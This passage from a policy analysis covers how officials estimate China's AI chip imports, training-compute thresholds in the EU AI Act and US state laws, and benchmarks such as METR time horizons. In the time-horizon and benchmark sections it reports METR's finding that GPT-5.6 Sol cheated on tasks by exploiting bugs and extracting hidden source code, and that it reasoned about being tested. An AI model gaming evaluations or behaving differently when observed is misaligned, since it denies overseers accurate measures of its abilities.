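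Early signs suggested that sales might fall far short of the cap. CNAS noted in January that Chinese customs officials had reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to the Institute for Progress. But Nvidia had made only about 250,000 for China when it paused production in early March to wait for Beijing's approval.

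### What the licence records showed

US law protects licence information from publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) says the bureau gives this information to the chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee on request. The committee can then publish it if secrecy would harm the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee did so on 19 November 2026. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026) says companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. The bureau had approved 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

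This total is close to the CNAS figure of 890,000, probably by coincidence. CNAS expected AMD to account for only about 40,000 H200-equivalents, but in the records, AMD's approvals for Didi and for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent alone come to roughly 225,000 chips, going by the quantities in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Either AMD had sold far more chips in the United States than CNAS thought, or the bureau approved more than AMD could ship under the cap.

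The number of chips requested is a poor measure of demand. ByteDance and its subsidiary, for example, appear in applications from both Nvidia and AMD, and a buyer might seek approval for both companies' chips without intending to buy both. The gap between 3.4 million and 879,868 also doesn't show how many chips the bureau refused, because the bureau returns some applications without action. Al Arabiya's *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023) reported that, of 242 applications to supply blacklisted Chinese companies decided in early 2022, the bureau approved 192, denied 19 and returned 31 without action.

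Approvals can also greatly overstate exports. The bureau made this point in 2021, when the same committee released records of licences worth almost $103 billion for sales to Huawei and SMIC. It said that approvals alone could not provide "meaningful insight into the exports going to these two companies", according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. In 2023, it added that licences usually last four years and that companies leave many partly unused. The bureau was defending itself against critics, but the 2026 records support its argument, because as of 11 May they listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped", according to Inquisitr.

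Some comments on the records ignored this difference. McGuire called it "astonishing" that companies on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China. The approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD come to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total approved. Nobody has published these companies' share of the chips that arrived.

### From approval to use

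Kessler told a House hearing on 14 July 2026 that H200s had begun shipping to China and that "very few" had shipped. This was the first official confirmation of the shipments, according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress.

Nvidia's sales of H200s and related chips in China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At $27,000 each, the reported price for Chinese buyers, that would be about 89,000 chips. The number of H200s would be lower if some of the revenue came from other products. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China and, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, expects no revenue from data-centre computing chips there in the following quarter.

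As with Singapore, an estimate for China could easily use the wrong revenue figure. Customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong accounted for $11 billion of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, or about 9.5%. Dividing $11 billion by $27,000 per chip gives more than 400,000 chips, but some of those may never have gone to China, because the revenue is sorted by where customers are headquartered.

The table shows how much each measure would add to two estimates of the computing power China makes for itself in 2026. It counts every chip as one H100-equivalent, which slightly understates the computing power of AMD's chips.

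| Measure | Chips | Increase over 390,000 (CNAS, all Chinese production) | Increase over 880,000 (Epoch AI, Huawei only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million | 870% | 390% |
| Highest H200 forecast under the cap | 1 million | 260% | 110% |
| Approved | 879,868 | 230% | 100% |
| Shipped by Nvidia, quarter to 25 October | About 89,000 | 23% | 10% |
| Installed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

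The row for shipments leaves out AMD, whose deliveries are not public, and the few H200s that Nvidia shipped earlier. Even if these doubled the total, it would still be only about a fifth of the number approved. China's AI developers can use these chips only once they are installed, and the number installed could be lower still if some are in warehouses or waiting for data centres. No row includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have rented in other countries. The Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals on 16 November.

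Smuggling probably brought in much more computing power than these licensed sales. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times Nvidia's estimated H200 shipments in the quarter to October 2026. Its 90% range runs from 189,000 to 1.29 million. That range is wider than the total number of chips the bureau approved, so even perfect records of licensed exports would leave most of the uncertainty about China's imports unresolved.

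The Substrate's forecast could still turn out right about the total but wrong about where the chips came from. It included the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s from legal H200 sales and 200,000 from Huawei's Chinese production. Nvidia's known shipments are less than a fifth of the first number, while Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is more than four times the second. Together, those shipments and Epoch's estimate come to about 970,000 H100-equivalents, or 390,000 B300s, well within The Substrate's range. That would be accurate enough for comparing China's total with America's, but an official deciding whether to allow more H200 sales needs to know how much of China's total came from American exports.

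## Training-compute thresholds in law

A training-compute threshold leaves officials less room to weigh a rough estimate against other considerations than a chip-licensing decision does. A developer whose model is just above the threshold has legal duties that a developer just below it doesn't, so an error that would hardly matter in a national compute total can decide whether the law applies to a company.

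### The rules in Europe, California and New York

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

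| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Start | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 in California, 1 January 2027 in New York |
| Who calculates the figure | The developer | The developer |
| Error allowed | 30% | No margin stated |
| What counts | All compute that adds to the model's capabilities, with exceptions | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
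| Who can contest the result | The developer, before the Commission | No special procedure; the state attorney general enforces the law in court |

In both California and New York, the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature first passed a version based on training cost, then amended it in 2026 to follow California's. Revenue is usually much easier to check than FLOP, so the compute figure matters less in these states than in Europe.

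The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. The amendment kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, but postponed many duties for other kinds of AI. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Measuring compute under the EU guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave the calculation of training compute to the developer, who can track chip use or count operations. The developer makes an estimate before the main training run begins. If it expects to cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The estimate should be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement, and the developer has to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.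 The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A 30% margin is far tighter than outsiders can achieve for a closed model, but it still matters near the threshold. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be within the margin but on the wrong side of the threshold. A developer whose model really took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.3 × 10^24 and stay within the margin, though this would not be acceptable if it knew that figure was too low. The Commission also wants notifications to give two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, which suggests more precision than the margin allows.

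Whether a model exceeds the threshold can also depend on how training compute is defined. Developers have to count the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute for public synthetic data, safety testing, failed experiments, and training separate models that score the main model's answers.

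Developers can also leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, which means training a model to imitate another, usually larger one. A small model can therefore gain many of a much larger model's abilities while almost none of the larger model's training compute counts toward its total. This exclusion makes the total easier to calculate, especially for a developer who doesn't know how much compute went into the parent, but it makes the total a weaker indicator of what the model can do.

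Companies that modify someone else's model face a different test. Such a company normally takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't be expected to know or estimate that figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This fallback can be much stricter. For a model the size of Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the ordinary test would allow 46 times as much compute.

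### Contesting a classification

A developer whose model crosses the EU threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so does not pose systemic risk. The developer has to provide the evidence, such as benchmark scores or forecasts of them. The European Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe.

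The duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, the duties have applied since the model met the condition.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An outside estimate of a model's compute could prompt an alert, but the estimate alone places no duty on the developer. If the Commission designates the model, the developer can ask for a reassessment of the designation after six months.

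### Choosing the thresholds

Outsiders provided much of the advice behind the EU's rules. The Commission's research centre published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to measure, set and verify such thresholds. Max Negele also co-wrote RAND Europe's submission on Europe's 4.8% share of compute. Among his colleagues on the study, Lennart Heim worked on the cluster dataset behind that figure, and Jaime Sevilla directs Epoch AI. They were well qualified, but the Commission was getting advice on thresholds from the same small group whose numbers it would need to judge those thresholds.

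Erben and colleagues acknowledged that much of their guidance came from limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, because most developers of reasoning models had not shared how they trained them. They said they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. Their main suggestion was to aim the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

In its published questions and answers on the EU AI Act, the European Commission cites a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI when it says that training a model at the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations costs tens of millions of euros.

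The European Commission used its own outside estimates to set a lower threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. To choose that number, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models, most with between one and four billion parameters, and got totals from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One was an image generator whose developer had disclosed 200,000 chip-hours but not the utilisation. The Commission assumed 50%, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range, the total would be 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

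The 10^26 threshold, which appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, has a weaker basis, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls it arbitrary. The paper notes that published compute figures for proprietary models come from third parties, and its own entry for Gemini 1.5 shows how easily such figures go wrong. It lists the model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, citing an outside estimate, but Epoch AI gives that figure for an earlier model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and only 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both numbers are above the EU threshold and below the American one, so the discrepancy would not have changed the model's classification under either.

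### Forecasts and the count so far

Legislators also need to know how many models a threshold will cover in a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and run length. It then assumes that other models will be spread below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, adjusts for how many developers can keep up, and counts the models above the threshold.

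| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The highest figure in each forecast is eight or nine times the lowest. The scenarios are based partly on judgement, including a poll of 13 Epoch AI staff, and the researchers lowered their investment figures after finding that the first versions needed an implausible amount of electricity. The count also covers only notable models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited. Still, Erben and colleagues would regulate at most 20 models, and even the conservative scenario has three times that many above 10^26 in 2030. A legislator can therefore be fairly confident that a fixed threshold will cover more models than that limit allows, without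 knowing which scenario is right.

The forecast is much harder to check, because the developers with the largest models publish so little. In mid-2025, Epoch AI could put only two models above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The median forecast was 10 such models by the start of 2026, assuming that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, that growth implies a run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year later. The largest in Epoch AI's data is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. The public data can't show whether growth has slowed or developers have trained larger models that outsiders can't measure.

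More is known about the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models judged to be at or above it, but only nine had estimates in the highest-precision category, and eight had no numerical estimate. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above it.

The 33 models came from 12 developers. That was already near the top of the range planned for in the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months. The AI Act requires the Commission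 to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would be a much better count than any of these figures, but it would miss models whose developers wrongly failed to report them.

### Finding models whose developers have not notified

Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by reviewing recent releases from companies with enough chips to train one, the top models on benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. When a developer had disclosed too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimated it from the model's test scores.

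It checked this method on models with known compute by hiding each true figure and estimating it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Some errors put a model on the wrong side of the legal threshold. Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese open model, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator relying on the test scores would have suspected its developer, Alibaba, of failing to make a notification that the law did not require.

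The method also works least well for reasoning models, which now include many of the leading models that regulators most need to assess. Epoch AI did not use it for these models because they spend extra compute while answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest. Epoch AI could say only that OpenAI's o1 and o3 were probably above 10^25, given OpenAI's resources and the likely size of the underlying models.

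Outsiders have even less evidence about models that companies use only internally, because no public release or leaderboard scores reveal them. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still fall under the AI Act.

The Commission can now request information directly from developers. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, a few weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security and another, to more than 30 companies, about copyright and missing summaries of training data. The description does not mention training compute. But the Commission can demand the documents needed to check compliance and can fine developers that give false or misleading answers, so an outside estimate only has to be accurate enough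 to show which developers are worth asking.

### A model near the line

Suppose an outsider estimates a model's training compute at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, with a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way. Suppose also that the error is log-normal, which means the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction, so:

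standard deviation = ln 3 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.67

distance to the threshold = ln(10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^24)) ≈ 0.22

The threshold is 0.22 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.33, standard deviations above the estimate, so the chance that the model exceeds it is about 37%. The table gives the same calculation for other estimates and ranges. Its first results column treats the Commission's 30% margin as a 90% range of a factor of 1.3.

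| Estimate (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10^25 if the range is a factor of 1.3 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Under 0.1% | 15% | 31% |
| 8 × 10^24 | 8% | 37% | 44% |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 87% | 61% | 55% |
| 2 × 10^25 | Over 99.9% | 85% | 69% |

A developer's own compute figure is usually enough to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold, unless the model is very close to it. Outside estimates for closed models are commonly uncertain by a factor of 10. With that much uncertainty, even an estimate of twice the threshold leaves only a 69% chance that the model is above it. That chance should be somewhat lower still, because the calculation ignores that small models outnumber large ones.

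A list of models estimated to be above the threshold leaves out this uncertainty. If ten models each had an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, uncertain by a factor of 3, the list would include none of them, although three or four would probably belong on it.

Inflection AI said its 2024 language model, Inflection-2.5, had used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25, so Inflection-2.5 would have used 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. But Epoch AI listed it at 10^25 because it outperformed Inflection-2, which had reportedly used that much. This guess is reasonable but uncertain, since better training methods could also explain the improvement.

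Wrongly treating a model as above the threshold burdens its developer with risk assessments, incident reports and security measures, and takes up regulators' time. The burden is heaviest for small companies, which have fewer staff to share the work. Missing a model that is above the threshold can let a possibly dangerous system reach the public without the required checks. If a model has a 37% chance of being above the threshold, treating it as above is worthwhile when a miss would do more than 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm (0.63 ÷ 0.37).

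How confident a regulator needs to be before acting depends on the action. A letter asking for the developer's calculation takes little effort, so even a 10% chance that the model exceeds the threshold could justify one. Imposing the full duties based only on an outside estimate would be much harder to defend, especially when the developer has the actual figure.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The US government also tried using compute thresholds to control exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule extended licensing of advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, controlled the export of some models' weights (the parameters a model learns in training). It took effect before the public could comment, but companies had until May to comply with most of it.

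For most countries outside a group of close allies, the rule capped imports of AI chips at a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million through 2027, with exceptions for approved data-centre operators. At 15,800 TPP each, that is 50,000 H100s. The bureau could have tracked imports against the cap using licence applications, which list each shipment's TPP. But deciding whether the cap was generous or strict required an estimate of how much computing power countries already had.

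The cluster dataset that Pilz and colleagues published three months later probably missed most of Europe's capacity. It recorded 50,000 H100-equivalents in the whole EU, exactly the cap for a single country, so anyone relying on it could easily have overestimated how generous the cap was.

The export control on model weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted those less advanced than the best open-weight model. The reasoning was that restricting a weaker model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. To apply the exemption, officials and exporters needed to compare a closed model with the best open one. The training compute of open models is often fairly easy to estimate because developers such as Meta publish the inputs. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25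 FLOP, well below the 10^26 threshold.

The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before most of its requirements were due to apply, so the caps never had a real test. The official record of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule links to a later entry for its rescission.

### A first filter or a proxy for danger

Compute has a practical advantage over other measures of risk because a developer can estimate it before training a model, while capability tests require a model to test. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders may be able to verify compute without seeing a company's secrets, for instance through the cloud provider that supplied the chips. Training compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold mostly spares small companies. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy but think the alternatives do worse on these points.

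Most of the experts who support thresholds want them only as a first filter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says compute may be most useful for picking out models that need further evaluation. Although it is meant to guide policy, it describes the thresholds in operations per second, while the laws count total operations. It also placed 10^26 above the frontier in March 2025, a month after the release of Grok-3.

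The main objection to these thresholds is that the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, or 8 to 216 over three years. A model as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 might need only 1.3 × 10^24 in 2026 at the slower rate, or 5 × 10^22 at the faster one. The lower figure would not even meet the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model.

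Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. R1 would have reached the threshold only if its extra training had used twice as much compute as V3. R1 could therefore fall outside the presumption of systemic risk despite the alarm it caused, although the Commission can still designate such a model by other criteria.

Models can also improve after training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe how performance rises when a model uses more compute on each answer, by reasoning for longer or producing several answers and choosing the best. This extra compute does not count towards the training total. Erben and colleagues write that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened for this reason, and because developers increasingly use other models to generate training data.

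These objections weaken the case for some uses of a threshold more than others. A regulator who wants to cover every model above a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering the threshold as training became more efficient, and would soon be regulating many developers, whereas one who wants to watch only the most advanced models should keep raising it. The AI Act mostly takes the second approach, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this is not a fixed level.

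Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted to raise the threshold, to reduce the burden on local companies. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted both models from France's Mistral on the mid-2025 list (1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

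The Commission can change the threshold without revising the whole act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, and it appears not to have made one since.

A threshold that moved automatically with the largest training run would avoid these delays. In Epoch AI's median forecast, only 11 notable models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, which is close to the number that Erben and colleagues want to regulate. But applying such a threshold requires knowing the size of that run. A one-tenth threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if the largest run used 5 × 10^26, as the public data suggest, but 2 × 10^26 if it really used 2 × 10^27. A developer whose training compute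 fell between those two thresholds could not tell whether the law applied to it until the competitor with the largest run disclosed its compute.

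## Capability scores and the US–China gap

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so governments also rely on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks whose answers a program or an expert can check. A raw score such as 74% on a coding benchmark means little to a minister. Researchers therefore convert scores into figures that are easier to quote, such as the length of task a model can complete or how many months China trails the United States.

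### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon, which METR now publishes for leading models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. People often mistake it for the time an AI system can work unattended.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an expert's guess if it has no reliable timings. A model then attempts each of more than 100 tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, so it amounts to this:

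odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^k

The exponent k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model's 50% horizon is 8 hours and k is 1, its odds of success are 1 to 1 on an 8-hour task, 2 to 1 on a 4-hour task and 4 to 1 on a 2-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the model's 80% horizon is 2 hours.

These scores are averages over tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

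METR gets its 95% range by resampling. It redraws the set of tasks at random, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, fits the curve again, and repeats this many times. If the test has few tasks hard enough for the model to fail, losing one or two of them moves the whole curve, which widens the range.

| Model | Scoring | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
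| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard (cheating counts as failure) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs with cheating discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The last three rows come from one evaluation in June 2026. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or broke a task's rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the top of the range rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The standard range of 5 to 40 hours excludes both other estimates. It allows for chance in the choice of tasks but not for the decision about how to score cheating, which mattered far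 more. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied mostly on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that there are few of the longest tasks, and that their human completion times are more often guessed than those of shorter tasks. Smaller errors also occur. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered this to 12 hours after correcting a curve-fitting mistake, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

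The ranges have held up reasonably well on older models. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new figures fell within the old ranges. Even a noisy estimate can be informative. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. The next month, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too low.

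Press reports sometimes get the trend wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, but Cotra describes the trend from 2019 to 2025 as a little less than two doublings a year. Four months fits METR's later estimate for models since 2023, which Metavert gives as 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. Over a year, two doublings make horizons four times as long, while doubling every 129 days makes them about seven times as long (5 to 11 times across the range).

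METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR staff found none of the designs useful.

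AI agents also do worse on real work than the time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of at most a few hours, well below the 11 or 12 hours that METR measured for models released earlier in the year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. But METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that its human timings describe a new contractor, who would be slower than an employee familiar with the project. The chart is better evidence of how fast models are improving at one kind of task than of how much work an office could give them.

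### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines several dozen benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a model can get a score without results on every benchmark. Epoch sets the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

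In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it, according to Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's calculation, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little less than a month of progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

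An overall score can hide which model leads in a given subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 points to 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, by 167 to 164.

Two points is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 152.0, with a range of 148.8 to 157.2. That range spans 8.4 points, or about seven months of progress at the trend rate.

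The choice of tests can matter just as much. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that the company Artificial Analysis published three versions of its index in about a week. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61 in the first and 57 to 55 in the second, and the two tied at 53 in the third. The models were the same, but the company had dropped one test and added others.

### How benchmarks mislead

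Developers train models on text from the internet, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers, so a model can score well from memory. To counter this, Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over those updates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, has built a private benchmark called PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language.

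The tester's set-up also affects the score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese model, used a prompt from the model's developer for the maths questions, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Testers also decide which tools a model can use and how much text it can generate on each task, and a low limit can make a capable model look weak.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. On one set of maths questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 97.8% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 95.0%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. An official who saw only the maths results would think GLM-5.2, the Chinese model, was slightly better.

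Some models also recognise when they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score may not reflect its behaviour in ordinary use, and repeating the test won't fix that.

The last problem is that a model can solve a task on one try and fail it on the next, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours. Even a small error rate adds up over repeated use. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. High reliability is also hard to measure. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon because an accurate one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

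In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed about 100 studies of benchmark shortcomings. They found contaminated data, tests that do not measure what they are supposed to, and incentives for developers to chase high scores. The review matters for the AI Act because developers can cite benchmark scores when they contest a systemic-risk classification.

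### "Three to six months"

On 10 June 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks told a conference in Washington that China was not years behind in AI. "Maybe they're 3-6 months," he said (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). He was warning that too much regulation could hurt American companies. The White House later clarified that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

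Sacks had used the same range in an earlier interview, reported in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. There he based it on a single comparison, saying that DeepSeek's R1 was about as capable as OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier.

Epoch AI's scores largely support Sacks's range for January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R1 scored 139.3, between o1-mini (136.6, released in September 2024) and the full version of o1 (142.7, released that December), which put DeepSeek one to four months behind. An updated R1 from late May 2025 scored 141.8, still between the same two American models, which were by then eight and five months old. Sacks's range was therefore probably a little too short by the time he gave it in June, though each of these scores is uncertain by a few points.

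The longer record also suggests a larger gap. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Sacks's range covers only the low end of that span, but journalists kept using it. In early 2026, PolitiFact cited it when checking President Trump's claim that the United States was leading China "by a lot".

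### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese models and found each behind the best American ones. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost and security. In November, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still trailed the leading American models.

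A more precise figure came on 1 May 2026, when CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five subjects: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI used a method from exam research that treats models as students and tasks as questions:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

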